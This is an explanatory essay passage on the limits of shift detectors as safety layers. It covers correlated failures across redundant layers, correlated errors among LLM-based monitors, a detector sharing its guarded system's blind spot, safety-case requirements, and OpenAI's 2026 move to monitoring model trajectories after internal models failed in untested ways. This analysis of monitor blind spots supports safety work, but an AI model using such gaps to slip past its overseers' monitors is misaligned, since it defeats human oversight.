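*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) uses species estimation to improve the training data. It defines unknown unknowns more narrowly, as test examples missing from the training data. The method needs neither test data nor a person to check labels, but it assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same.

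It relies on training data that come from several overlapping sources. If most records appear in more than one source, the sources have probably covered most of what they can reach. If many appear only once, a lot is probably missing. The Good–Turing estimate gives the coverage,

C = 1 − f₁/n,

and dividing the number of different records by C gives a first estimate of the total. For example, if 1,000 entries contain 600 different records, of which 300 appear once, C is 0.7 and the estimated total is 857, so about 257 records are missing. The estimator that Chung and colleagues use, called Chao92, adds more when some records are much more common than others.

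The method sorts the data into ranges of one important feature and estimates how many records are missing from each. In ranges where many are missing, it can then give more weight to existing records or create artificial ones.

When the task was to predict the fuel consumption of cars from data that came mostly from one city, artificial records drawn from a smoothed version of the data greatly reduced the error, while reweighting did worst. On photographs with the same colour bias as before, artificial images helped more than reweighting, which helped only slightly because there were almost no black cats to give more weight to.

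Chung and colleagues also paid people online to collect real data. Artificial records improved predictions of films' revenue from their budgets, but made little difference to predictions about the height and weight of basketball players. The researchers expect the method to work when the missing examples cluster together and resemble rare examples in the training data. It is unlikely to help when the missing examples are extreme outliers.

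Duplicates can reveal only items that the sources could have found. Chung and colleagues mention people who are hard to reach in a census, such as those who are homeless or fear contact with the authorities. If every source misses the same group completely, more entries from those sources can push the estimated coverage towards 100% while the group is still missing.

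## What the cases mean for detection as a safeguard

Layers of protection can all miss the same problems, just as several sources of data can all miss the same people. A second layer adds nothing when it misses exactly what the first one misses, so whether it helps depends largely on why the first one fails.

### Four causes of missed changes

A detector can miss a change because the data contain no trace of it or because the detector's score discards the trace. It can also miss a change because it has too few observations to distinguish the trace from chance, or because finding the trace takes too much computation even with enough data.

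In the three middle columns of this table, "yes" means that the raw data contain the evidence, although a detector may need examples or an assumption to use it.

| What changes | Why a detector misses it | One input | Unlabelled batch | Labels | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, in the same photographs | No difference in the data | No | No | Yes | Labels, or a known link between inputs and answers |
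| Fewer people speak the local language fluently, so the same education predicts a lower income | No difference in the recorded data | No | No | Yes | A record of fluency |
| Letters replace digits but keep the digits' scores | The score discards it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The images themselves, or another score |
| Dogs arrive with the features of cats | The features discard it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Features that separate dogs from cats |
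| A coin moves to a new place in a video game | The score discards it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raw images and examples of moved coins |
| A drone starts to overcorrect its tilt | The score ignores the order of readings | No | Yes, in order | Yes, in the next reading | A model of normal motion |
| New inputs fall in a thin gap in the training data | Too few observations to locate the gap | Only if the gap is known | Yes, if they repeat | Yes | A minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs, or unlabelled inputs from use |
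| The mean input moves by a tenth of a standard deviation | Too few observations | Barely | Yes, with about 1,000 inputs | Only if errors increase | More inputs |
| Patients with many recorded features cluster where plausible diagnostic rules disagree | Too much computation | No | Yes, in principle | Yes | A simple, known training distribution, or answers to chosen queries |

A better score helps only in the rows where the old score or features discarded something. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) measures how much a better score could add, using balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's power and the share of normal cases it leaves alone. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between normal and faulty cases. If that distance is 0.4, the maximum is 70%, so a monitor that reaches 62% can improve by at most eight percentage points. The calculation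 requires knowing both distributions, so it can diagnose a monitor only for failures that someone has already thought of.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose two layers of protection each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, 1% of failures get past both, but 10% do if both layers miss the same failures.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes a common cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a shared sensor, power supply or maintenance procedure. If this happens with probability q_cc, and the layers otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

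probability that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁ q₂.

The next table keeps each layer's total miss rate at 10% and varies how much of it comes from a blind spot that all the layers share:

| Failures in the shared blind spot | Missed by two layers | Missed by three | Missed by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

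*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the two extremes for ten layers to argue that AI safety researchers should find out which techniques fail under the same conditions. In the middle rows, even a 2% overlap means that the eight extra layers add almost no protection.

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would produce programs with separate faults. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 each failed on less than 1% of cases, yet on some cases eight programs failed together.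 If those 21 had failed independently, the chance of even one such case in the experiment would have been below about 1 in 50,000.

The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of those, independently, but never on the rest. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. In fact, both programs fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that such a pair can still be well worth having. In this example, adding the second program reduces failures tenfold rather than a thousandfold. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) comes to a similar conclusion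 about conventional software.

The overlap can be large when layers run the same code. In a nuclear case study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) graded factors such as separation, testing and safety culture, and estimated that common causes account for 4.5% of failures in one group of hardware components and 42.9% in one group of software components. If those shares applied to two layers that each miss 10% of failures, the pair would miss 1.4% with the hardware share and 4.6% with the software share.

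Testing can expose shared failures, but it can't easily rule them out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two layers together miss at most one failure in a million would take a test with about 3 million failures and no misses.

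Detectors built from different companies' AI models may miss the same failures too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though answers leaked into the training data may have affected some questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. These figures come from forecasting, so they don't measure how often two safety monitors would miss the same failure, but they support the warning in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that a different provider or architecture is weak evidence of independence. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated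 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they make similar mistakes.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest pairing a complex system with one so simple that it may contain no design faults. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a second, much simpler hard-wired one. Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing any design fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple system contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Multiplying is less straightforward when assessors are unsure of both numbers, because the uncertainties in the two may be linked.

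A speed limiter or a cap on an insulin dose might be simple enough for such a claim, but a learned detector of unseen classes is not, because nobody can write down exactly what it should flag.

### A detector with the same restricted view

A blind spot shared by a detector and the system it guards is hardest to fix when both use the same restricted information. *Removable Defects* (Qian, July 2026) analyses a detector that decides whether a system acts or asks for help.

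Suppose a warehouse robot has a black-and-white camera. Blue drums are safe to lift and red drums explode when lifted, but the two look identical to the camera. If a detector uses the same camera and lets the robot lift 80% of the blue drums, it will also let the robot lift 80% of the red ones. Qian calls this result the coupling lemma. It is the two-world argument, with safe and dangerous drums as the two worlds.

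The economic consequence is that the detector becomes worthless. Say that lifting a blue drum earns 1, asking for help costs 0.2, lifting a red drum costs 1,000, and 1% of drums are red. If the robot lifts a share q of the drums, its average payoff is

q(0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000) − (1 − q) × 0.2.

The best choice is q = 0, so the robot always asks for help and loses 0.2 per drum. If the penalty for an explosion were only 50, the best choice would be to lift every drum, for an average payoff of 0.49, and the detector would again not improve the payoff. A detector with a colour camera could let the robot lift every blue drum and ask about every red one, for an average payoff of 0.988 with either penalty.

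Qian describes the proofs as elementary. The paper's contribution is to treat the detector's placement as a design question. A designer may limit what a system can do, or what it observes in order to act, but should not limit its detector in the same way.

Under the theorem, this restriction differs from a limit on the detector's rules. If a detector receives colour images but can apply only certain rules, unlabelled data from the warehouse may help the designer choose the right one, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work on abstention. If it receives black-and-white images, knowing exactly how many drums are red still doesn't show which ones are red.

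The result concerns the worst case, and Qian acknowledges evidence that a detector that shares a classifier's internal features can beat a separate detector on average. The positive results also depend on the designer declaring the dangerous categories correctly. A system that asks for help with anything undeclared can handle a category the designer left out, but not an explosive drum in a category the designer declared safe.

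### What a safety case has to state

Developers of safety-critical systems usually present their evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a detector, the developers should specify which shifts the detector covers, why those shifts are detectable, what evidence supports this, what consequences false alarms have, and what limits harm when no alarm sounds.

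Describing the shifts as "unfamiliar inputs" is too vague. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three problems for a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions. A rare European sign is within those conditions but may have too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough images. A detector that flags foreign signs may not flag the other two cases. None of the three categories covers a familiar sign whose legal meaning has changed.

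The guarantee developers can offer depends on what they assume about the shift. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways of predicting safety violations. One has a slightly stronger guarantee, but it holds only if the shift stays within a stated distance of the original data. The other adapts as it runs and has a weaker guarantee that covers any shift. A safety case that cites the stronger guarantee needs a reason to believe the shift will stay within the stated distance.

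Evidence can look better than it is when observations share a cause. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example requirement that a car must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of one. If misses were independent, a car with ten frames of each sign would miss a sign in all ten about once in 10 trillion signs. But a car that missed one sign in 20 in all ten frames, and recognised the rest in every frame, would also meet the requirement.

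False alarms can far outnumber real ones when danger is rare. If one image in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector with a power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 90 of the 100 dangerous images in a million. It also raises almost 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. Making the car brake at every alarm may cause more accidents than it prevents, and a person who has to check every alarm may soon stop paying attention.

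The last item, what limits harm when the detector raises no alarm, matters most for shifts that leave no trace in the inputs. For those shifts, a safety case should show that the other protections are enough without the detector.

### What standards and developers ask of monitors

Current standards for cars require developers to justify a monitor but leave much of its design to them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods. Hawkins explains that developers must set requirements for keeping the AI safe in operation, report any part of the input space where it fails to meet its requirements, and argue that their chosen protections are effective. In Hawkins's example, a component may reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state. Those checks cover known camera faults,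 so they do not replace a search for unknown ones.

Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the monitoring, the immediate response, and how to correct the problem afterwards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition, the assumption being monitored, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the alarm. The deadline is essential because an alarm that comes after the last chance to brake is useless. The paper also covers how the monitor itself can fail, for instance through stale information or too many alerts.

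Some safety cases already include an OOD detector. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites SMIRK, an automotive system whose detector can stop unreliable outputs from directly influencing the car's actions. But *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report only whether a limit has been crossed, not how probable a failure is. Their output is therefore hard to combine with a target such as a maximum number of missed stop signs per mile.

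Developers of general-purpose AI face a wider range of possible failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model it used internally for long tasks had failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole trajectories, the sequences of actions a model takes, before restoring limited access. Monitoring a sequence can reveal a pattern that no single action does, as with the drone's tilt. But OpenAI learned what to test for only after the failures had happened.

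OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed in August with plans to strengthen monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff must halt a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule decides in advance how staff handle an ambiguous alarm, but it has no effect when there is no alarm, so containment has to limit the harm from whatever the monitors miss.

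### Useful layer, wrong target or certified abstention

Supporters of detection as one layer among several can accept every theorem about its limits. Dung and Mai argue that no single safety technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own, so protection has to come from several imperfect ones. On this view, a detector only has to catch enough of what the other layers miss.

That last condition should decide which detector to use. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of failures. A new detector that catches 90% of all failures, but only 20% of those the existing layer misses, lowers the combined miss rate to 8%. A detector that catches only 60% of all failures, including 60% of those the existing layer misses, lowers it to 4%. Benchmark results give the share of all failures a detector catches, but not its share of the failures the existing layer misses.

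Li and colleagues object that popular scores don't measure novelty. Other critics say that novelty is the wrong target, because harm comes from wrong actions, many of which follow familiar inputs, and stopping a system on every new but harmless input makes it less available. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore weighs the safety a monitor adds against the availability it takes away, and prefers interventions only for hazardous misperceptions. This is a convincing reason to judge detectors by the harm they prevent, but a less convincing reason to abandon them, because predicting harm also requires an assumption about unfamiliar situations, and novelty can be useful evidence that the assumption is failing.

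Certified abstention, as in PQ and TDS learning, can limit errors even when an attacker chooses the test inputs, and its assumptions are explicit enough for an outsider to challenge. A benchmark average offers neither advantage. Certified abstention may well be the best option for a component with a few well-understood inputs, such as blood measurements. The guarantees are currently out of reach for large image classifiers, and they no longer hold for any system when the correct answers change. I expect most safety cases to need an ordinary detector for now, and something other than a detector for the changes it can't reveal.

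### Audits, sensors, limits and delays

Labelled audits complement detection most directly, because they can expose a change that doesn't affect the inputs. Suppose an operator checks 100 random decisions a day and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. With a normal error rate of 5%, this causes a false alarm on about 3% of days. If the error rate jumps to 15%, the audit detects it on the first day about 94% of the time. But by then, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will have made about 1,500 mistakes, 1,000 more than usual. Audits also need prompt labels, which lenders, for example, don't have.

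A second source of information can reveal a change before anyone makes a mistake, provided that it measures something the first does not. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which one sensor measures two coordinates of an object's position and another measures their sum. Neither responds to the third coordinate, so combining them does not reveal movement in that direction. Designers can find this gap before building the machine by listing what each sensor can observe. A shared processing step can undo the benefit of separate sensors. Littlewood and Rushby warn of this after describing a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data.

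Restricting a system's operating conditions reduces the number of shifts it can meet. A delivery robot that stays on one campus, at walking speed and in daylight, will not encounter motorway traffic. Some restrictions need only simple checks, such as a map boundary or a speed limit, and these checks are better candidates than a learned detector for Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel. The restrictions also make the robot less useful, and they do not rule out every shift, because the campus itself can change.

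Reversible actions reduce the harm from a missed change even if nobody can describe the change in advance. In Qian's model, the expected loss from missed dangers is

share of dangerous tasks × miss rate × loss per missed danger.

If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector misses 10% of the fraudulent ones, and each miss costs $10,000, the average loss is $1 per payment. Capping payments at $500 lowers it to at most 5 cents. Without the cap, the miss rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.5% to achieve the same reduction, and an attacker who found the detector's blind spot could raise it again. The cap would still limit the loss on each payment, but it would not stop the attacker from making many small ones.

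A bank could instead hold large payments for a day so that it can cancel any that turn out to be fraudulent. That works only if an audit, a second source of information or a customer's complaint can expose the fraud in that time.
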